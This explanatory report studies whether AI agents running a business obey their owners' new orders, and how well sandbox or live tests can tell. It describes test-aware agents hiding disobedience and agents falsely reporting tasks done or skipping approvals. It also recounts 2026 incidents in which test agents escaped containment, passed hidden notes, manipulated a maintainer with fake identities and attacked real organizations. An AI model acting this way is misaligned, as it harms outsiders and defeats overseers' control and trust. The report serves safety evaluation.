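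The supplier order also has to last a week, and some evidence suggests that models obey prohibitions less as conversations get longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Qwen 3.5 397B's compliance with one prohibition fell from 60% at the fifth turn to 10% at the twenty-fifth, while it always followed two instructions that required an action. But its compliance with four other prohibitions never fell below 90%, and another model, Gemma 4 31B, still followed every instruction at the twentieth turn. The owners could repeat the order each morning, but a probe with daily reminders would not show whether the agents remember an order they receive once.

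### Orders that pass through other agents

In many AI-run organizations, the principals' order reaches a lead agent, which has to pass it on. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied how a restriction can weaken as it passes between agents. In one example, a company wants to send a summary to a vendor, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewing agent recognizes that this blocks the action. The handoff note describes the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the summary.

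The main experiment covered 1,296 such episodes with six model configurations, and in all of them the reviewer had correctly identified the problem. When the note kept the restriction intact, the next agent never took the forbidden action. When the note left the missing approval for someone else to settle, the restriction lost its force in 77% of cases and the next agent took the forbidden action in 61%. With repeated summarizing, the restriction lost its force in 97% of cases, but this led to forbidden actions in only 32%.

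The most effective single repair was an explicit label that work must stop. In a test of damaged notes, adding it cut forbidden actions from 81% to zero. Restating which approval was missing, without the label, cut them only to 73%. The wholesaler's owners should therefore check that the note to the procurement agent includes the instruction "do not buy", not just a concern about the supplier.

A correct final action can hide a broken handoff between agents. In another test, Sun and colleagues left the damaged notes unrepaired and told the last agent to check whether it had authorization. Forbidden actions fell from 85% to under 2%, although 95% of the notes were still defective. A wholesaler could likewise pass a probe because one careful agent caught the problem, then fail in an emergency when the order bypassed that agent. Reading the internal messages after a pass would reveal this weakness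 without another probe.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers designed several kinds of handoff to put pressure on the restriction and told the last agent to treat mere caveats as non-binding. The tasks were synthetic, and the restrictions were standing conditions, so nobody gave a new order partway through.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build other agents, provides evidence from less contrived work. A main agent delegated the coding to a sub-agent that saw only what the main agent wrote to it. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the main agent knew a necessary technical detail but never passed it on. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both strong models, each made this mistake in 4 of 18 builds. Orders from the owners differ from technical details, but agents would have to pass them on through the same kind of delegation.

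### Whole organizations

An organization can continue with its old plan even after the right agent receives a new order. *When the Plan Changes* (2026) describes a simulated environment for studying teams whose objective changes. It points out that revising one agent's plan does not inform its colleagues or replace their assignments. Some old commitments should also survive the change. For example, the wholesaler still has to pay for goods that the supplier delivered before the pause. This work comes closest to redirecting a whole organization, but it uses a simulation that the paper does not claim is socially realistic.

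Other studies of AI organizations measured something different. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten tasks were to write business proposals in situations where US agencies had taken action against real companies. The other two involved software, and one of these concerned a system that saves money by treating fewer hospital patients but misses cases of sepsis as a result.

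With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but followed standards such as the developer's published rules for the model's behaviour less closely. Across the tasks, single agents scored 2.9 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more tasks, which raised their scores, but the gap was still 2.3 points with refusals excluded. AI graders gave most of these scores, though human raters found the same gap in a sample of 74 proposals. Shen and colleagues also tested four other models and do not claim that every model has this problem.

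The principals' orders never changed, so the study measured whether teams respect standing rules while pursuing a goal. It also found that when some agents refused to take part, their colleagues stopped emailing them and continued without them. If the wholesaler's procurement agent obeyed the pause, other agents with access to payments might work around that agent in the same way. Addressing the order to every agent would reduce this risk, which a test of the procurement agent alone would miss.

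Zeng and colleagues ran a simulated company, MiniCorp, on GPT-5.6 Sol, and instructions to its leading agents did change the company's behavior. The researchers told three of these agents in one version of the company to accept early advertising losses for the sake of later sales, and gave no such guidance in another. Over 26 weeks, the guided company spent about $1,700 on advertising and the unguided one about $50. However, the agents had this guidance from the first day, so they had no earlier strategy to abandon. The result also comes from a single pair of runs.

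Zeng and colleagues also tested sudden changes, but these were events such as a supplier shipping faulty goods, not new orders. In 11 of 20 runs, the company proposed and approved the action the situation called for, and in another four it did part of what was needed. One incident between two agents looks more like disobedience. A supply agent asked a colleague to pause 19 out-of-stock listings. The colleague sent back detailed data and marked the task complete without pausing any listings. Owners who judged a test by the agents' task lists would have recorded this as obedience.

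The simulated company also had a backlog, with 58% of its 30,248 work items carried over from the week before. A new order would have to compete with this backlog, so agents could act on it late even if none objected.

An experiment with a manager agent suggests that enforcing orders inside an organization has its own drawbacks. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of agents write reports on 43 laptops. Each laptop got one report from a team whose manager could order up to two revisions and one from a team whose manager could only comment. The teams whose manager could order revisions wrote slightly less useful reports, scoring 4.62 out of 5 against 4.72, and processed about 50% more text. Their drafts before any revision were as good as the other teams' reports.

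The assignment never changed, and Agachan and colleagues measured the quality of the reports, not whether the workers obeyed. The difference was also small. Still, an organization can comply with corrections and do worse work as a result, so owners who test a redirection should check both whether the agents obeyed and how good their later work is.

### From failure rates to a chance of disobedience

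The best current evidence suggests that a single agent given a verified order to stop fails to obey between zero and about 12% of the time, depending on the model and the work. If the order isn't verified, the failure rate can approach half. Owners who know which model their agents use and how orders reach them can use a much narrower range, but they should estimate again if they change either one.

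These rates cannot simply replace the wholesaler's 10%, which is the chance that the whole organization would fail its owners in an emergency. A halt succeeds only if every agent that can make purchases obeys. Suppose the wholesaler has 20 such agents, and each ignores an order 1.4% of the time, the average in the developer sessions. The chance that at least one agent ignores the halt is about 25% if their failures are independent, and 1.4% if they all fail on the same occasions. For agents that share a model, the chance is probably somewhere in between, but none of the experiments shows where. Orders lost in delegation would raise it further.

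The experiments also leave out most of what would make a redirection unwelcome in a real business. No customers or suppliers were pressing the agents in the halting tests to finish their health check or programming task. MiniCorp's agents had been doing business for months, but nobody ordered the company to reverse its strategy. Researchers could test such an order by replaying a late stage of the simulation with and without an instruction to drop the company's best supplier. This would give owners their first direct estimate of how an established AI organization responds to an order against its interests, though only in a simulated market.

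## How well sandbox results predict live behaviour

A late-stage replay of a simulated company is still a simulation, so the owners need to know how well obedience in a sandbox predicts obedience in the business. A live probe adds the most when the sandbox misses a lot of disobedience. The sandbox misses some because its simulated world makes the order too easy to obey, and the rest because of evaluation awareness. That awareness misleads the owners only if the agents both recognize the test and behave differently because of it. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately, and the evidence that agents recognize tests is much stronger than the evidence that they change their behaviour as a result.

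### Can models tell a test from real use?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five differently worded questions about whether each record came from a test, and its share of "test" answers was its score for that record. The researchers then calculated how often a model would score a random test record above a random real-use record. Guessing would give 50%. The models ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, and in each commercial family the newest model did best.

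These figures measure what models can work out when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. The wording of the question also made a large difference. When asked about the purpose of certain realistic programming and office tasks, GPT-5.4 hardly ever said it was to measure its performance, but when asked where the records of those tasks came from, it answered "a test" about nine times in ten.

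A disguised test can be given away by clues in its task or in its environment, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) studied the two separately. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) collected records of its staff using Claude Code, a programming agent. An AI model summarized each task, and the institute ran it again in a simulation. Since the tasks were the same, only the environment could give the simulation away. When models saw a real and a simulated session side by side, most did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The same models could easily pick out scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, often because the situation seemed unusually sensitive.

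A live test removes only the clues in the environment. The wholesaler's real inbox contains nothing fake, but an unexplained order to drop a good supplier is as odd in the real business as in the sandbox, so the AI could still suspect a test.

Newer models may be harder to fool. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models would attack uninvolved outsiders during 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tools' responses were fake in 89% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the others in less than 10%. The researchers left Astra out of another part of their study because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

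An agent that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models. In every model, this activity distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness. For the same reason, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does not treat a model's silence about testing as evidence that it is unaware.

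Reading a model's internal activity is not yet a dependable alternative. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer when it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's internal activity, and none worked reliably.

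### Does recognition change behaviour?

In the simplest experiments, researchers tell a model that it is being tested. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, sent 199 harmful requests to four models in English and five Indian languages, with a short note before each request. Refusals rose by an average of 13.8 percentage points when the note called the conversation a formal safety evaluation, but by only 2.5 points when it said that the service logged responses to improve its quality. The small effect of the logging note is mildly reassuring for owners, who will want to keep logs anyway.

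Other effects are small or inconsistent. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tried four changes of wording on each of 35 mostly small open models. Only 21 of the 140 combinations showed a statistically significant change in how often a model complied with harmful requests. Telling the models a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. But telling them the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2%, so the models may have been reacting to a hint that the request was serious.

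Nayan and colleagues also compared their measures of awareness across models. Only 1 of 15 correlations was significant, although that one linked skill at recognizing tests with the response to changes in wording. An owner therefore can't use a model's score on a recognition test to work out how much its behaviour will change in a sandbox.

Neither study measured obedience to an owner's new order, and in both the models learned about the test from a note. Agents that work out for themselves that they are being tested may react differently. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took its attack to the final stage in 60% of runs and considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2%. Later Anthropic models reached that stage in 1% of runs or fewer, but they suspected such a test much more often. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement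 comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

Suspicion can also make an organization look less obedient than it is. An agent that thinks its whole environment is fake may see no harm in ignoring an order about an imaginary supplier, though it would obey the same order in the real business. Owners who find signs after a sandbox run that the agents were suspicious should check what they suspected before deciding which way the result is biased.

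### Forecasts from real conversations

Developers can avoid many of the clues in invented scenarios by reusing real situations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method on ChatGPT models made by their employer, OpenAI.

The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any they find to their list. They then finalize the instructions an AI grader will use to recognize each kind. The share of replies the grader flags becomes the forecast. After the release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can compare the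 forecast with what happened.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In cases where it could be compared with a conventional set of difficult prompts, the method was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

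Some forecasts were far off. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. For that model, the method was also no more accurate on average than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though it did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed substantially. Owners who haven't changed their agents might therefore learn as much from last year's records as from a simulation.

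The method greatly reduced signs of evaluation awareness. In conventional alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. The model reasoned about how its overseers would judge it in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12%. Most of these test rates are two to three orders of magnitude higher than in real use. In the simulated deployments, every measure of awareness was within 2.6 times its rate in real use.

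Replaying real conversations still leaves some clues that the model is being tested. Li and colleagues found that models judged conversations written by some developers' systems to be more test-like than those written by others. The difference persisted after a new model rewrote up to nine of the latest messages. A wholesaler that replays its old agents' records to a new model may have the same problem.

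### From one reply to a week of business

Williams and colleagues simulated one reply at a time. Simulating more of the conversation did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early trials, but most chats don't involve moving stock or money. When the wholesaler's owners tell it to stop buying from a supplier, the buying agent cancels orders, the supplier offers a discount, and the pricing agent reacts to falling stock. Each step depends on the ones before it, so mistakes accumulate. If each simulated response has a 1% chance of containing an error the agents would notice, a chain of 100 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

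The researchers made some progress on this problem using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used a coding agent. A second AI model imitated the tools the agent called. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With basic imitation, the simulated session fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the imitator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

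A wholesaler's engineers could give their simulator old emails, that day's stock records and read-only access to price lists. A program run again from the same state will usually return the same result, but the engineers have no comparable way to reproduce the reaction of a supplier's sales manager, who might respond to a lost order with a discount or a lawyer's letter.

A simulation also reveals only the failures that its sampled situations trigger. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. Few firms have even a million records, and those records may not include an order the agents would resist.

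### Making the simulation more realistic

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents two techniques for making audits more realistic. In these audits, one AI model, the auditor, plays the user and the tools while another, the target, does the work. With critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each move, and a copy of the target criticizes them and chooses the one that looks most like real use. DISH runs the target inside the software that programmers normally use with it, so that its instructions and tools match real work.

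To measure realism, the researchers showed a copy of the target one audit and one real session and asked which was more realistic. If audits were indistinguishable from real sessions, the copy would pick the audit half the time. The table shows how often it picked the audit.

| Target model | Standard audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
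| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The audits improved for every model but remained easy to recognize. Even when the researchers recreated tasks from real programming sessions, the better of the two techniques won less than 20% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues' near-perfect disguise for models from 2025 seems to work less well on these newer ones.

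The more realistic audits also produced different misbehaviour. The score for concerning behaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the standard audits, but in the realistic ones it more often went along with harmful tasks that a plausible superior had included in routine work. During long jobs, Opus 4.8 more often skipped approval steps and reported actions it had not taken. GPT-5.5's score fell largely because it no longer took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in the realistic audits. A crude sandbox can therefore miss the failures that matter most to a business and produce others that would never occur in one.

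Making the audits more realistic also made them drift away from what they were supposed to test. With GPT-5.5 as the target, the score for keeping to the intended test fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The wholesaler's engineers could easily make the same mistake. The simplest way to make an unexplained order to pause look real is to give a good reason for it, but that makes the order less unwelcome.

### What a pass is worth

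With the example's rates, a sandbox pass multiplies the odds of disobedience by about 0.63, which lowers the chance from 10% to 6.6%. A live pass multiplies the odds by about 0.11, which lowers the chance from 10% to 1.2%.

The difference between 0.63 and 0.11 depends on how often disobedient agents behave well only because they are in the sandbox. Suppose they recognize the test in some runs and act exactly like an obedient organization, which still fails 5% of the time by accident. In the other runs they act as they would in the business, where the probe catches them 90% of the time. The sandbox's 40% detection rate then means they hide their disobedience in about 59% of runs. The last column of the table shows how much a live probe adds to the sandbox's net value, after subtracting the damage the probe does.

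| Runs in which disobedient agents hide | Disobedience caught by the sandbox | A pass multiplies the odds by | Chance of disobedience after a pass | Value added by a live probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.11 | 1.2% | none |
| 25% | 69% | 0.33 | 3.5% | none |
| 50% | 48% | 0.55 | 5.8% | $9,500 |
| 59% | 40% | 0.63 | 6.6% | $12,900 |
| 75% | 26% | 0.78 | 7.9% | $19,300 |
| 100% | 5% | 1.00 | 10% | $30,750 |

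The live probe is worth its damage only if disobedient agents hide their disobedience in at least about 26% of sandbox runs. No study has measured how often this happens in an organization. It happens less often than agents recognize a test, since some agents that recognize one will not change their behaviour. If the wholesaler's agents recognized the sandbox in 89% of runs, the rate at which Astra called its tools fake, and recognition made disobedient agents obey in half of those runs, they would hide in about 45% of runs. A live probe would then add about $7,300.

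The table assumes that agents never recognize the live probe. If they recognized it often enough to cut its detection rate to 50%, a live pass would multiply the odds by 0.53, making it little better than a sandbox pass.

The table also holds the sandbox's false-alarm rate at 5%. The rate could be higher if obedient agents ignored orders because the supplier was obviously fake. At 20%, a failure would raise the estimated chance of disobedience to only 18%, compared with 47% in the original example. With a false-alarm rate above about 25%, a failure would no longer justify restructuring.

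### Records of ordinary orders

The easiest evidence to get is the firm's own record of how its agents responded to past changes in orders. In a normal year, the wholesaler's owners might change the delivery rules, end a promotion and switch hauliers. Studying the responses adds no risk to the business, provided the records stay confidential, and because the orders were real, the agents had no test to recognize. Nobody seems to have published such a study of an AI-run organization, but the owners could do one themselves.

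For each change of orders, they would record when they gave it, which agents received it, when an agent last contradicted it, whether they had to repeat it and whether the old behaviour later returned. The results, taken from payments and shipping records, would show whether orders reach every agent, how long they take to work and how well they last. If a new delivery rule took two days to reach the procurement agent, an emergency halt sent the same way might take as long.

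The owners can also use the records to check how realistic the sandbox is. They could give the simulated copy the same ordinary orders and compare its response with the firm's, much as Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts after each release. If the copy changes hauliers in an hour and the firm took two days, the sandbox probably leaves out a backlog or a delegation problem. A close match suggests that the environment is realistic, but it doesn't show how the copy or the firm would respond to an unwelcome order.

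The records will contain few unwelcome orders, because most changes serve the profit target and owners may avoid orders they expect to cause trouble, or withdraw them when the agents object. An organization that would disobey unwelcome orders is just as likely to obey welcome ones as an organization that would obey both, so a thousand records of obedience to welcome orders still leave the chance of disobedience at 10%.

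Mildly unwelcome orders are more informative. Suppose a disobedient organization ignores 10% of them and an obedient one fails to carry out 5%. Each order carried out then multiplies the odds that the organization is disobedient by about 0.95. If the results are independent, eight or nine such orders provide about as much evidence as one sandbox pass.

The owners should look first for the few past orders that seriously hurt the business, such as recalling a product or ending a profitable promotion after complaints. If the agents obeyed one that was as informative as the live probe, the chance of disobedience would fall to 1.2%, too low to justify a live probe. Because such orders usually came with a reason, they are better evidence than an unexplained pause of how the agents would act in an emergency, when the owners will normally have a reason to give.

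If the records contain no such order, engineers can insert one in a replay, for example on the day the owners changed hauliers. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a similar method, LURE, which replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end. Because the inbox and history would be genuine, the order itself would be the main clue that the replay was a test.

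## AI tests that reached real people and systems

A replay built from the wholesaler's real inbox contains real addresses. If the sandbox is connected to the outside, an agent that cancels a simulated order may send the cancellation to the actual supplier. The calculations so far have assumed that sandboxed tests do no damage. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and a government institute disclosed tests in which agents had reached real people and systems.

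Most of these were tests of hacking ability. The testers told agents to break into computers, usually with some safeguards switched off, and did not give them new orders partway through to see whether they obeyed. The incidents are therefore good evidence about how tests reach real people and systems and how long testers take to notice, but weaker evidence about how much harm a buying agent would do after being told to stop buying.

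### A British test with an open connection

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests whether agents can break into simulated networks called "cyber ranges". In late July 2026, it compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but the agents could use the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute allowed this because a capable human attacker would have internet access and the agents needed to download tools. To measure the models' full ability, the institute had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking.

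In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in one run. Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another name. The project apparently had nothing to do with the test. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a blog post about the case, reproduces a diagram from the institute's technical report in which the agent finds the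 project through a keyword search and seems to mistake it for part of the task.

The agents started acting outside the test's limits on 25 July, but nobody was watching the runs live. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff found the malicious code, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

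The institute found no resulting harm, largely thanks to cautious outsiders. A human reviewer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only inside an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access, according to the diagram. Neither person had agreed to take part in a test. The institute acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

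The lack of harm is therefore weak evidence that the hazard was low, because a tired or trusting maintainer might have accepted the code. Owners who count only the damage from their past tests, and not the near misses, will underestimate the hazard.

### Was the connection worth its risk?

Internet access made the test more realistic, but it did not have to be unlimited. The institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges, which it aims to keep realistic. Limiting the connection to a short list of download sites would probably have provided most of the same information with much less risk.

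The open connection did lead to a discovery that would have been impossible in a sealed range. The institute had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way without specific prompting, and it has changed its procedures as a result. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Willison is more critical. He was surprised that the institute had not restricted the network at all, but not that agents in such a setup attacked real targets.

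The value of the discovery does not determine whether the decision was good. The institute did not expect agents to target real people, so it had not weighed what it would learn from this against the harm. It could also have learned much of the same lesson with less harm by using monitoring that stopped an agent at its first message to a stranger.

The institute says the test produced mixed evidence on whether the agent understood that its actions were real. The setting was confusing. According to OpenAI's (2026) statement on tests by outside partners, the instructions described a hacking exercise, named the simulated networks the agents could attack and put several systems off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules. These problems cannot fully explain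 why agents overstepped, because some did so even when they had the instructions they needed.

An agent that mistakes a stranger's project for part of a game needs clearer boundaries, while one that knows the stranger is real and carries on needs different training or less access. The institute cannot tell which kind of agent it had, so it cannot be sure which remedy would work. The wholesaler's owners could face the same problem if a buying agent misbehaved in a live test.

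The institute's most useful admission is that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Years of harmless runs with weaker agents had not shown that such access was safe for more capable ones.

The wholesaler's hazard estimate could also go out of date without anyone noticing. Adding a live probe after a sandbox pass gains the owners about $12,900, after subtracting $26,550 in expected damage. If that damage rose by about half and everything else stayed the same, the gain would disappear. That would take seven months if the damage agents can do doubled every year. The owners should therefore date the estimate and make a new one whenever the model behind the agents changes, even if the last probe went well. The new figure could also be lower, since a more capable model may be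 better at detecting that it is about to hurt someone.

Outsiders may eventually answer some of these questions. In August, the institute was working out the scope of an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR has called for investigations into whether an agent actively deceived people and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The institute is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, so its earlier clean record is uncertain.

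### Tests that were supposed to be sealed

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were not allowed onto the internet and could install software only through an internal service. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) says the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to the test, and broke into its production systems to look for them. A short list of approved download sources would therefore have been safer than the British institute's open connection, but would not have guaranteed containment.

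The leak also spoiled the test, because results from agents that steal the solutions don't show how well those agents can solve the problems. OpenAI therefore learned less from the runs that did the most damage.

OpenAI's August technical report describes several earlier chances to stop. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the software service, and an internal team noticed some of this and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the responders on duty advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were passing notes by a new method and had reached the public internet again.

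Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, in its review, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

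The alert of 27 June shows the weakness of monitoring without a rule for stopping. People saw the warning and traced it to the right test, but they had to judge whether to stop, and they judged wrongly. The restart on 7 July shows a different mistake. OpenAI closed the routes the agents had used, but the research model behind many of those agents had trained during the weeks when agents were using the forbidden channels. If a wholesaler's sandboxed buying agent emails a real supplier, the engineers cannot go back to their old hazard estimate after blocking the email, because the leak is evidence that their analysis was wrong, and possibly that the agents look for ways out.

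The OpenAI incident led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The models did not have to escape the test environments, because the machines had internet access. Their instructions stated that there was none. This mismatch came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that builds such tests and supplied the environments.

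The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. Each time, it eventually recognized that the system was real but continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had noted in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed 2026. A newer research model broke into one company's application, realized that the target was unrelated to the exercise, and stopped on its own.

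Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but notes that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The false statement about internet access probably made the harm more likely. This is a problem for owners who want to reassure their agents that a test is harmless, because if the sandbox accidentally lets agents reach real systems, the agents that were told it is only a simulation may be the most dangerous.

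Other developers also had incidents in tests at Irregular. An OpenAI model exploited a real website it mistook for the fictional target, and The Record reports that Meta blamed a misconfigured test there for an attack on an outside network. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company's engineers checked the fictional name but missed the real domain. The wholesaler's sandbox would have this problem by design, because the agents' notes are full of real suppliers' names and addresses.

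The time it took the testers to notice varied from days to months.

| Test | Internet access | Incident began | Testers noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Allowed | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym | Blocked, but agents got through | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular | Left open by mistake | April | 23 July | About 3 months |

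Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the causes differed but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's current technology chief, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detecting an incident afterwards will not be enough. Even the shortest delay in the table would take up almost half of a one-week redirection probe.

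Irregular points out that its own tests are hard to monitor. Agents in a hacking test behave suspiciously throughout because their task is to hack, and the real attacks usually came hundreds of steps into a run. The wholesaler's test is easier to monitor because a buying agent in a sandbox has no legitimate reason to contact anything outside it. A single outgoing connection can therefore set off the alarm and end the run.

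### How much sandbox hazard the owners can accept

The table shows how hazardous a sandbox run would have to be, in the wholesaler's example, before each plan lost its advantage over the alternative. The last column expresses that hazard as the chance, per run, of a leak that does $2,000,000 of harm, the invented figure used earlier for serious harm to outsiders.

| Plan with the sandbox | Alternative | Hazard per sandbox run that removes the advantage | Equivalent chance of a $2,000,000 leak |
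|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, then live after a pass | Live only | $9,400 | 0.47% |
| Sandbox only, with the $20,000 charge on live probes | Live only | $16,500 | 0.83% |
| Sandbox only | No test | $27,250 | 1.4% |
| Five sandbox runs with independent errors | One sandbox run, then live after a pass | $3,300 | 0.16% |

Repeating the sandbox test leaves the least room for error, because each run is another chance for a leak. Five sandbox runs looked like the better choice when each was counted as free, but a hazard of $3,300 per run is enough to make the plan with a live probe better.

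Published rates do not show whether a particular sandbox is above or below these limits. Irregular puts its incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If each incident did $2,000,000 of harm, the hazard would be under $200 per simulation, and the owners could ignore it. In the British test, agents went out of bounds in 8% of runs. If one in ten of those runs had done $2,000,000 of harm, the hazard would have been about $16,400 per run, enough to reverse the first and last comparisons in the table.

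The wholesaler's true figure should be well below the second figure if its engineers do their work. Its agents are ordered to stop buying rather than to break into something, and they keep their usual safeguards. But the British and Anthropic cases required only an open connection, and an ordinary buying agent with a working email account could also reach outsiders through one.

The owners can check for an open connection before they give any unwelcome order. An engineer working inside the sandbox can try to reach an outside website, send a message to an address the firm owns, and try each password in the agents' notes on the real accounts. The engineer should repeat these checks before every run, because a software update can reopen a connection and, as Irregular has learned, a fictional name that is safe now may later become someone's domain.

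### Live tests with limits on who can get hurt

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six AI agents on real tools while keeping most of the risk among people who had agreed to take part. The agents had their own email accounts, lasting memory and almost unrestricted control of their isolated virtual machines, and they talked to people mainly on private chat servers. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

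The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, revealed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their own machines. In one case, a researcher asked another person's agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole email setup, with the researcher's approval but not its owner's, and lost access to its mail. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not.

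The design kept the risk low because the damage fell mainly on researchers and machines they could rebuild. It also limited what the study could show. The agents rarely took the initiative, even when told to act autonomously, and usually asked for detailed instructions, so they were some way from running an organization. The researchers had ignored the software's security advice against letting several people use one agent. Most of the tests also involved requests from strangers, whereas a test of whether an AI-run organization obeys new orders involves orders from its owners.

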